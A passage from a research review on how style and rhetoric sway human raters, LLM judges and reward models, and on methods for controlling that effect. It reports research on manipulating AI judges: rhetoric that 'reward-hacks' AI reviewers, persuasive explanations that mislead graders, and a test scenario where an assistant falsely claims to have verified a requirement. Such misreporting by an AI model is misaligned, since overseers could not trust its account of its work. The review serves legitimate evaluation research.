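- **Logic:** Llama did not seem to check the reasoning. One essay claimed that self-driving cars could get confused by GPS and drive down stairs, and Llama neither explained this claim nor removed it.

Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten text 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. If the rewriting left most of the reasoning unchanged, better presentation probably explains much of this preference. A study that rewrote only its most florid arguments could therefore give those arguments a new advantage.

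A model asked to improve a text may change its meaning, and narrower instructions don't reliably prevent this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and sometimes asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" from the conclusion and changed the premise to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which counts against that conclusion.

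Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Cutting pronouns can remove evidence, such as a nurse's report of twenty years' experience with patients, even though the result may sound more neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues also represented each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are meant to sit close together. The models' edits moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did. This evidence is weaker than the example, because an essay's position depends on its wording as well as its meaning. The models had also received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes.

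Rewriting is especially likely to alter hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model then compared how certain the original and the paraphrase sounded. Its judgments matched the average human view better than a typical individual annotator's did. The paraphrases changed the level of certainty in 38–64% of the scientific sentences and 24–38% of the medical ones. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. These rates are too high to ignore, although some of the changes are debatable because human annotators agreed only weakly about certainty.

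Their further tests have practical lessons for neutral rewriting:

- Telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of distorted scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. The errors then roughly balance across many arguments, but any one rewrite may still be wrong.
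- Making the models always choose the most probable next word, a common setting for reproducible research, increased distortion.
- Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A failed rewrite should therefore be redone from the original.
- Larger models were not reliably better. On medical paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 27% of cases and Haiku in 29%.

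### Listing and checking the content

Software can help list an argument's premises. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts an argument's premises and conclusion, and a logic program tests whether the conclusion follows. An LLM judge then checks whether the reconstruction represents the argument correctly, includes every premise the argument needs and leaves out unnecessary ones.

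In one of their examples, the argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The system's first attempt relied on a general principle about anything that prevents such development. The judge rejected it because the principle would also cover celibacy, which the author clearly didn't have in mind. The judge accepted the second attempt, which compared only contraception and abortion. A neutral rewrite could likewise turn a claim about two cases into a general rule that is much easier to attack.

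The three criteria are useful for neutral rewriting, but the system has a different purpose. It makes most arguments valid by adding unstated premises, which account for 41% of the premises in the resulting dataset. For the hospital argument, it could add "If patients have a right not to be deceived, hospitals must disclose every error." Putting this premise on the list, labeled as not stated by the author, would show what a reader has to accept, but including it in the rewrite would repair the author's argument.

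Off-the-shelf models can also supply such premises. The method in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses one to generate the missing link between a premise and a claim in an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated. Proving that the conclusion follows doesn't show that the author intended that link, because a reconstruction can be logically complete and still misread the text (*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, 2026).

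The final comparison with the original can also be partly automated, but LLM checkers need testing. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 to look for changes of fact. Priest tested the checkers with edits that deliberately altered important facts, and they flagged 99% and 98% of these. At least one checker flagged 6.5% of the complaints rewritten in one plain, polite style, but both flagged only 0.2%.

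The checkers disagreed more often about rewrites that imitated writers of different ages and backgrounds. Claude flagged 3.3% of these and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A checker that catches deliberate changes may therefore still miss subtle ones. Human readers should check the hedges and statements of duty themselves, and a third reader can settle disagreements.

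### How rewriting affects verdicts

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, rewrote arguments to vary one part of their register, how emotional they sound. They built 250 test instances from five collections of English or German arguments. Each began with two arguments for the same side of an issue, one chosen as emotional and the other as unemotional. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the first and a more emotional version of the second. Annotators chose the more convincing argument in the original pair, and then in three more pairs with one or both arguments reworded. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, which would have invited them to apply their views about whether emotion belongs in arguments.

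The ranking stayed the same in roughly 54–62% of cases, depending on the collection. When it changed, the direction depended on the type of argument:

- In three collections of parliamentary debates, stronger emotion made arguments more convincing more often than less convincing, by an average of 8 percentage points.
- In arguments from an online debate portal, the two effects were about equally common, at around 18% each.
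- In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, stronger emotion made arguments less convincing in 30% of cases and more convincing in 14%.

Emotion can have a small effect without changing the ranking if one argument is clearly ahead. Rewording alone might also change the ranking, and we don't know how often, because the study had no rewrites that kept the emotion. The equal rates on the debate portal are what random changes would produce. The unequal rates are better evidence, and they suggest that removing emotion would lower the ratings of some kinds of argument and raise those of others.

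The result for the German collection may mostly reflect emotion GPT-4o added. Its calmer versions barely lowered the arguments' emotional intensity (from −0.38 to −0.46 on the study's measure), while its emotional versions raised it sharply (from 0.08 to 0.76). Emotion a model inserts into a factual argument may put readers off more than emotion the author chose.

Crowdworkers compared 50 rewrites with their originals to check that the content was the same. The average similarity was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content and 5 meant identical content in a different style. That is good enough for a study of broad trends. But a rewrite that dropped the word "usually" might still score 4, and GPT-4o was told to keep the topic and stance but not specifically to keep premises or qualifications. A study that scores individual arguments needs the stricter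 check against a list.

Chen and Eger also tested eleven language models as raters. The models' rankings stayed the same at similar rates (about 48–68%), but they were poor at predicting which arguments people would find more convincing.

Priest tested rewriting every complaint in one neutral style before it was judged. Each complaint had 36 versions that imitated people of different ages, locations, levels of education and social status. GPT-4o-mini chose a remedy for the complainant, and its remedies were slightly more generous for educated and high-status styles. Neutral rewriting reduced the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%. The model's response to changes in the facts remained 99% as strong as before, so the rewriting had not simply made it less sensitive to everything.

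The same rewriting had a different effect on a second decision system, Jev. It turned small preferences for older and more educated styles into preferences of similar size for younger and less educated ones. One possible reason is that the vocabulary still partly reflected the imitated writer, even though the rewriting removed most differences in grammar and formality.

Neutral rewriting also didn't make decisions about individual complaints clearly more consistent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between decisions on two versions of the same complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be due to chance. A neutral rewrite is only one of many possible wordings, and the decision may depend on which one the model produces. Averaging the decisions over three neutral styles reduced the differences by 18%, although averaging any three decisions would have reduced them somewhat. Researchers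 who want to score single arguments should therefore make several neutral rewrites of each and average the scores.

Rewriting an argument in a neutral style can't fix a rater's misunderstanding of the reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions to mathematics problems that an LLM judge had misgraded by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues reduced self-preference by restyling but could not eliminate it.

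### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

When a model rewrites an argument to remove ornament, it may also correct typos, merge sentences or add a premise. The difference between the old and new scores then includes the effects of all these changes, so it doesn't isolate how much the ornament raised the score.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) compares the rewrite with a second rewrite, made from the first, that puts the ornament back, rather than with the original. The model wrote both texts, so its side effects should be present in both and cancel out.

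Let R(*y*) be the score of text *y*. Let Re(*y*, 1) be a rewrite of *y* that has the feature, and Re(*y*, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. If the original has the feature, its estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − R(Re(*y*, 0))

If the original lacks the feature, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(*y*, 1)) − R(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

In both cases, δ is the score with the feature minus the score without it. The average δ over all the texts estimates the feature's effect. Averaging only over texts that originally had the feature, or only over those that lacked it, can give a different answer, because removing ornament from florid arguments may not have the reverse effect of adding it to plain ones.

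To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to change how they began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although they had told it to change nothing else.

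A reward model gave a score of −7.6 to one review that started with a vowel and contained typos. The score was −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant, and it stayed at −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of reviews with and without an opening vowel both became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

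The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average depends on two assumptions:

1. The side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the model must be as likely to fix typos when it adds ornament as when it removes it.
2. The side effects add to the score separately. Fixing a typo must raise the score by the same amount whether or not the text is ornate, and whatever the text is about.

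The first assumption may not hold for some features. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an LLM judge gave direct rewrites an average quality score of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature but 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge's scores were 9.44 and 8.43. These scores measure overall quality and don't measure side effects directly, but a model that is worse at removing features may also introduce different errors when removing them. The second assumption could fail for the hospital argument. Readers notice its missing step more easily in plain prose, so supplying that step might raise the plain version's score by more than the florid version's.

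Reber and colleagues then measured the effect of length on several leading reward models. Simple comparisons of long and short answers gave much larger effects than RATE did, which suggests that the apparent length bias of reward models may come mainly from how researchers have measured it. In one example, a reward model gave 0.117 to a short answer about the history of first-person shooter games, typed mostly in lower case. The score rose to 0.155 when GPT-4o made the answer longer, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the improvement seems to have come from tidier writing. Comparing the original with the longer version gives a length effect of 0.038, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives about 0.007.

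Developers retrained the reward model OffsetBias to reduce several biases. According to RATE, the retraining reduced length bias less than simple comparisons suggest, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

Length may still influence raters. GPT-4o was instructed to change only the length of answers, so RATE leaves out most of the credit that long answers earn for containing more information. The experiments also covered only a few reward models. Three of five LLM judges preferred Soumik's padded answers, even though the padding added no new facts.

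RATE can be used with human raters too, as long as different people score the two rewrites. But it estimates an average effect and doesn't show whether any single rewrite is faithful to the original. Suppose the florid hospital text scores 5.0 out of 7, and ornament accounts for 1.0 of that. A model removes the ornament but also adds the missing premise, which is worth 0.6, so the plain version scores 4.6. When the model puts the ornament back, the premise stays and the score rises to 5.6. RATE gives 5.6 − 4.6 = 1.0, which is the correct effect of ornament. Yet both rewrites contain a premise that the author never stated, and the plain version scores 0.6 higher than the author's argument would have scored in plain prose. Readers still have to compare each rewrite with the original before treating its score as a rating of the author's argument.

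## Measuring how much of the gap a control removes

A style control nearly always changes a ranking, but subtracting random numbers from the scores would too, so a changed ranking does not show that the control removed the effect of style. Suppose a neutral rewrite moves a florid argument about hospitals from third place to ninth. Raters may have stopped rewarding its ornament, or the rewrite may have dropped a premise, and the new ranking would be the same in either case.

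To find out whether a control worked, researchers need a measure of soundness that doesn't come from the ratings. Checking the new scores against other people's votes isn't enough, because the voters may share the bias. Soumik's combined strategy, for example, raised Llama's agreement with human votes but lowered its accuracy on comparisons that have a right answer.

### Choosing a measure of soundness

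The most direct method is to insert a known error into a good argument and see whether raters notice. In the careful hospital argument, silence about an error is usually deception, so hospitals should usually disclose harmless errors. Changing the second "usually" to "always" makes the conclusion stronger than the premises support. This edit keeps the argument the same length, whereas deleting a premise would also change its length, which is a style feature.

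*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, shows how to score such a test. It planted 60 wrong digits and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula, in 120 correct solutions. Four LLM judges saw each altered step and, separately, the original. They got credit only if they flagged the altered step and not the original, so a judge that flagged everything would not get a perfect score. The judges flagged at most about a third of the conceptual errors.

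Researchers can plant only the errors they think of in test arguments, but the moral arguments that mislead people in practice may go wrong in subtler ways.

Questions with known answers give a firmer standard, but a bad argument can still reach the right answer. Moral questions with agreed answers also tend to be easy ones, where rhetoric makes little difference. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their model on fables with known morals, but their answer key only records the moral each fable teaches, which may be false.

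Experts can assess the argument itself, including its moral premises, but style may affect their ratings too, and they overlook things. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the rubrics that philosophers wrote for MoReBench and found that 44% didn't meet the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting the rubrics to meet it raised the models' scores on the same answers by an average of 18.4 points. Zhu and Lazar also had 11 language models write rubrics for 100 of the cases. The models' rubrics contained 5,748 considerations that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. Some of the models' extra considerations may be unimportant, but an argument that relied on a good one would get no credit for it under the philosophers' rubric.

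Formal methods replace the expert's impression with rules. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to select dilemmas for training. The program checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. It did not check whether both really were duties. Another formal method has debaters challenge each other under fixed rules and records who concedes.

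### Formal winners and crowd favourites

Robinson and colleagues used this second method in PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models debate. Debaters can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, ask a question, concede or retract. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's original claim or retracts their own. A debate is a draw if no one has won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part.

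The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also retrieve examples from a database of political arguments. The debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in UK healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between AIs, 36 between a person and an AI, and 12 between two people.

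To measure persuasiveness, 3,234 crowdworkers compared 1,386 pairs of four-turn excerpts and said which speaker's arguments were more persuasive. Seven people judged each pair, for a total of 9,702 judgments. Robinson and colleagues then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to these judgments and another to the results of the debates. The table shows some of the debaters.

| Debater | Rank by crowd preference | Rank by formal result |
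|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

In the crowd's ranking, all nine AI configurations finished above every student. In the formal ranking, a student came first and the AIs ranged from 2nd to 14th. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the AIs did substantially worse under formal adjudication, which is true of the two highest-ranked teams but less true of the AIs as a group. The AIs still took four of the top five places, and their average rank was 8th, compared with about 14th for the students.

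Three measures describe how far apart the rankings are:

- **Kendall distance, 0.381:** The rankings put 38.1% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would do so for 50% on average.
- **Footrule distance, 0.504:** This is the total number of places that debaters moved, divided by the largest possible total. It corresponds to about 5.5 places per debater, and unrelated rankings would average about 7.3.
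- **Krippendorff's alpha, 0.410:** This is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The two rankings are related but clearly different. Some of the difference is probably noise, since each student took part in only a few debates. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests, and all the debates were on one topic.

Winning under these rules also probably doesn't show that an argument is sound. An opponent may give way because the argument is good or because the opponent concedes easily. Each AI debater's own output determined whether it had lost, which favours models that rarely concede, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral adjudicator might produce different results. Mistral Medium, competing on its own, came second without ever debating a person. The rules also don't test whether premises are true, so the claim that silence is deception stands if nobody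 challenges it.

PERSUASIO is therefore evidence that persuading a crowd and winning a formal debate are different achievements. It doesn't show how much of the difference is due to style, because the crowd saw only the original wording. Repeating the crowd's comparisons with neutral rewrites of the excerpts would show whether the rankings move closer together.

### Moral premises

None of these measures can establish that a moral premise is true. Planted flaws still seem the best main measure for moral arguments, because researchers can put the error in the inference, where people with different moral views can recognise it. For example, people can see that "usually" doesn't support "always" whatever they think about deception. Researchers can also plant a false factual premise, such as a claim that patients never want to hear about errors. Experts who don't know which version is which should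 confirm that the original is good and that the planted flaw is a flaw.

The result then covers only errors of inference and fact. An eloquent argument from a false moral premise would count as sound if its logic and facts were correct. The omission could be large, because eloquence may be especially good at making a moral premise seem obvious, as in "trust is sacred". Asking raters separately whether they accept each moral premise would at least show whether eloquence changes their answers.

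### The two-by-two test

The simplest test of a control uses four versions of each argument: sound and polished, sound and plain, flawed and polished, and flawed and plain. Different raters score each version. Here are invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Flawed | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Another group reads the flawed argument after someone has shown them the flaw, and gives it 2.0. This is an estimate of the approval the argument deserves. The polished version therefore gets 5.1 − 2.0 = 3.1 points of excess approval, and the plain version gets 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. The share that the control removes is

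(3.1 − 2.0) / 3.1 ≈ 35%

The other 65% survives in plain prose, where a plausible explanation may be enough to hide the flaw.

This percentage depends heavily on the informed raters. People who have just been told about a flaw may mark the argument down partly because they think they are supposed to. To check, researchers could show another group a sound argument and point out a trivial blemish in it. If that lowered the rating by 0.5 points, a fairer benchmark for the flawed argument would be 2.5, and the control would remove 1.1/2.6, or 42%, of the gap. With 100 raters per group and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval around 35% runs from about 24% to 47%, without accounting for differences between arguments.

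Ratings of the sound argument are needed because a control that lowered every rating by 1.1 would also remove 35% of the excess approval. In this example, the plain style lowers the sound argument's rating by 0.8 and the flawed one's by 1.1. The margin between them grows only from 0.5 to 0.8, so most of the flawed argument's fall is a general drop in ratings.

Rewriting arguments in plain prose helps more when their styles differ. Without it, the polished flawed argument is rated higher (5.1) than the plain sound one (4.8). With both in plain prose, the flawed argument's rating falls to 4.0, below the sound one's 4.8. A statistical correction that subtracted the average effect of polish, 0.95 points, would also reverse the order. But it would leave the margin between two polished arguments at 0.5, because it would lower both ratings equally.

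RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has a similar design, with answers known to be correct or incorrect. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it presents both kinds of answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons in three groups. In the hard group, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style; in the easy group, the correct answer does; and in the normal group, the styles match.

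*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used RM-Bench to test a control that suppresses the internal features a reward model uses to detect markdown. Across six reward models, accuracy in the hard group rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, while overall performance stayed about the same. A gain in the hard group may mean only that the models relied less on formatting, without getting better at recognising correct answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier methods raised scores in the hard group but lowered them in the easy group, though its own method did not show this trade-off. A fall in the easy group is not necessarily over-correction, because a model that favours markdown gets some of those comparisons right only because of the formatting.

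A test with only hard comparisons can make a control look better than it is. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges 500 pairs in which the wrong answer had fabricated citations and the right answer had none. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 pairs. Warning it about this bias in advance corrected 62 of the errors, while asking it to criticise its first verdict corrected 28.

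However, a judge that always chose the answer without citations would have got every pair right, so the test can't detect a new bias against citations. It also doesn't show how many of the 106 errors the citations caused, because Claude might have got some of those questions wrong anyway. Comparisons in which neither answer had citations would have shown this. Yin and colleagues add that nobody has yet checked whether their results hold for subjective tasks.

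### Better judgment or stricter judgment

A control can help raters catch more flaws simply by making them harder to please. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates this from a real improvement. It needs a yes-or-no verdict, so researchers can ask raters to accept or reject each argument, or count every rating below some cut-off as a rejection. The hit rate H is then the share of flawed arguments that raters reject, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of sound ones that they reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

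d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discriminability, d′, measures how well raters tell flawed arguments from sound ones, and is zero if they can't. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a flaw they need before they reject an argument. A negative c means they reject arguments readily.

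These invented results show two controls that catch the same number of flaws:

| | Flawed arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Control A | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Control B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Control A makes raters stricter, and they reject twice as many sound arguments as before. Only Control B makes them better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. The two controls would look equally good in a study that tested only flawed arguments.

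In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see a review that exposed the mistake. The researchers varied how the recommending assistant described its own checks, from no description to a detailed one in which it falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

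When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the most detailed description reduced the models' accuracy from 80% to 70%. They caught at least 99% of the mistakes throughout, but the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Their d′, which measures discrimination, was 2.42 without a description and 2.68 with the most detailed one. These values are imprecise because the models missed so few mistakes, but they show no sign of worse discrimination. The change in c, from −0.94 to −1.58, shows that the models became more inclined to reject recommendations. Deleting the descriptions would therefore raise accuracy by ten points without making the models better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

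Instructions can also affect response bias (c) more than discriminability (d′). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) studied how 13 language models respond to different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. After controlling for prompt clarity, prompt type explained 29% of the remaining variation in c and 8% of that in d′. Telling raters to ignore style could likewise make them harsher without making them better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

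Researchers can mostly avoid the problem by asking which of two arguments is better, since even a strict rater has to choose one. The two arguments should have the same style if the aim is to measure how well raters tell better arguments from worse ones.

### Before-and-after evidence

A search found no studies that measured the gap between the persuasiveness and soundness of moral arguments before and after a style control. The closest evidence comes from other topics or from experiments without the necessary comparison.

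Priest's study of consumer complaints comes nearest to the two-by-two design. Priest varied the style of the complaints and also changed the facts in 200 of them, either adding a documented bank error with a financial loss or making the problem the customer's fault. Across the three decision systems, the difference between these two edits was 49 to 387 times the largest style gap. Neutral rewriting removed most of GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps and barely changed its response to the facts.

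Under a good control, decisions should respond to the facts, but the study could not be used to check whether those decisions were right because it had no independent record of what each complainant deserved. In a smaller repeat with 100 complaints, the reductions in the gaps were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues studied moral arguments and checked their model against outside tests before and after training. But every version they trained had a penalty for length, so we can't tell from the results what the penalty contributed. To measure that, they would have needed an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty.

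Experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues compare results with and without a control, but only on questions with known answers. They show that controls can correct many errors caused by formatting or fabricated citations. How much of the gap a control removes for moral arguments remains unknown, and the 35% above only illustrates the calculation.

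## What appeal survives the controls

Authors win approval partly through the premises they choose, the facts they report, how much they claim and the cases they discuss. A neutral rewrite keeps all of these, along with whatever appeal they have. Two large experiments with AI judges suggest that such choices can matter more than polished prose. One used scientific papers and the other used questions about images, so neither is direct evidence about moral arguments.

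### Emphasis and claims in scientific papers

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 120 papers submitted to a major AI conference and removed the authors' names. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produce 4,080 rewrites, 2,880 of which strengthened or weakened one of six features of presentation. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the rewrites without knowing which were which. The table gives the average change in a paper's overall score, on a scale where 6 is just good enough for acceptance.

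| Feature | Stronger and weaker versions | Stronger | Weaker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stress or play down the reported comparisons | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty | State the claims assertively or cautiously | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope | Frame the findings broadly or narrowly | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Contributions | Announce them or leave them in the narrative | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
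| Technical register | Use formal or plain technical language | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Use sophisticated or simple words and sentences | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Sophisticated and simple prose scored almost the same. Emphasis on evidence changed scores by more than half a point and the share of reviews scoring 6 or higher by 13 percentage points. Novelty and scope changed that share by 12 and 9 points. This fits the earlier finding that native-sounding English did little to raise a paper's score, while cautious wording lowered it. A control that only simplified the prose would leave in most of what affected these reviewers' scores.

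The reviewers also scored soundness, contribution and presentation separately. The evidence and novelty rewrites changed the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score. Asking about soundness separately is still good practice, but it evidently doesn't stop presentation from affecting the answer.

Instructions didn't help much either. Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with a strict prompt, in which they told reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to the rewrites. The difference between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one.

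These effects depend heavily on which models do the rewriting and the reviewing. Under the standard prompt, stressing the evidence raised scores by 0.32 points when Opus did the rewriting and by 0.08 when GPT-5.5 did. Making all six favourable changes at once raised scores across both prompts by 0.38 points for Opus's rewrites and 0.03 for GPT-5.5's. Among the reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the single-feature rewrites about 0.2 points below the originals on average, while GPT-5 mini scored them about 0.1 above.

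Low original scores tended to rise after rewriting, whatever the rewrite did, and high scores tended to fall. Chance probably explains part of this, because an unusually low first score is likely to be followed by a higher one. Comparing two rewrites of the same paper is therefore more informative than comparing a rewrite with the original.

The main doubt about the study is whether the rewriting kept the content the same. The rewriting models could change a paper's organisation, captions, tables and interpretation of its results. They were told to preserve the methods, values and findings, but the automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and code. A paper with a narrower scope may claim less, so it seems fair that the narrow versions lost points mainly for contribution. The changes in soundness scores are harder to defend, as with the cautious papers discussed earlier.

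Neutral rewriting may not remove the effect of what an author chooses to emphasize. Suppose the hospital argument cites a survey in which 70% of patients wanted to hear about harmless errors. One author writes that most patients want to know, and another writes that three in ten would rather not. Both sentences are true and already plain, so a faithful rewrite would keep whichever one the author chose. The appeal of that emphasis therefore survives the control unless emphasis is treated as style and the rewriting instruction includes a rule for it, such as giving both percentages whenever the original text contains them.

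### When a plain explanation misleads as much as a persuasive one

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain and persuasive text more directly, using a benchmark called JUPE. Fourteen AI judges saw an image, such as a medical scan or chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer with no explanation, with a plain justification, and with explanations that used 41 persuasion techniques, while the answer itself stayed the same.

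| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Persuasive explanations reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points and plain ones reduced it by 12.7, so replacing the persuasive explanations with plain ones would have recovered none of the loss. Cai and colleagues also had three language models rate how rhetorical the explanations were. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had no correlation with the drop in rejections (ρ = 0.00). However, no technique averaged as high as 3 on the five-point scale, so the study provides little evidence about very florid text.

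The judges' signal-detection criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 with either kind of explanation, while d′, which measures how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. Because they accepted more of both, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the problem.

An explanation apparently has to support the specific answer to persuade the judges. Generic text that supported no particular answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 of them stricter, by a large margin on average. An explanation that supports the answer can overturn even confident verdicts. Given such explanations, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" when no explanation was present, compared with 10% when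 given generic text.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations made them reject wrong answers less often, 77% of the time instead of 84%.

Contrary to the trend, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna followed the trend on a second dataset. Prompts that told judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But the conservative prompt raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0, so researchers would need to test it on the judge they plan to use.

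Persuasive wording can also do harm in text-only tasks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that it raised LLM judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average.

The 12.7-point figure can't be transferred to moral arguments. In JUPE, the image determines whether the answer is correct, regardless of the explanation, whereas a moral argument is judged on its reasons, and good reasons ought to make a rater more willing to accept the conclusion. Still, plain prose is not a neutral baseline for moral arguments either. A rater may accept a flawed argument because it gives a coherent reason for its conclusion, and a rewrite that keeps the reason will keep that effect.

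Moral questions may well be worse, because there is no image to check a bad reason against. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) offers some indirect support. It measures whether models give way more readily to nudges towards the right answer than to nudges towards a wrong one, on a scale where 1 means no difference. Models scored 1.58 on factual questions but only 1.04 on moral ones. Ambiguous questions don't fully explain the gap, since it remained when the analysis covered only questions on which at least seven of nine models had initially agreed (1.77 for factual questions, 0.94 for moral ones). Models might still discriminate better when given actual arguments instead of nudges.

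### Five appeals that plain prose can keep

The table lists appeals that a faithful rewrite of a moral argument would leave in place, with invented examples about hospitals.

| Appeal | Example in plain prose | Evidence that it raises ratings or persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the conclusion | The rater already thinks hospitals should disclose every error | Good, for logic problems and everyday arguments |
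| A vivid case | The harmless error is a child given the wrong drug, not a late vitamin tablet | Some, from charitable donations |
| A choice of comparison | Silence about an error is like a pharmacist hiding a mistaken dose | Weak, from charitable donations |
| An omitted objection | The text never mentions that constant disclosures might distract patients from serious errors | Mixed |
| Mature-sounding moral vocabulary | "Respect for dignity requires disclosure" | Indirect |

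For the last four, the claim that they raise ratings of soundness in particular is still conjecture.

### Agreement with the conclusion

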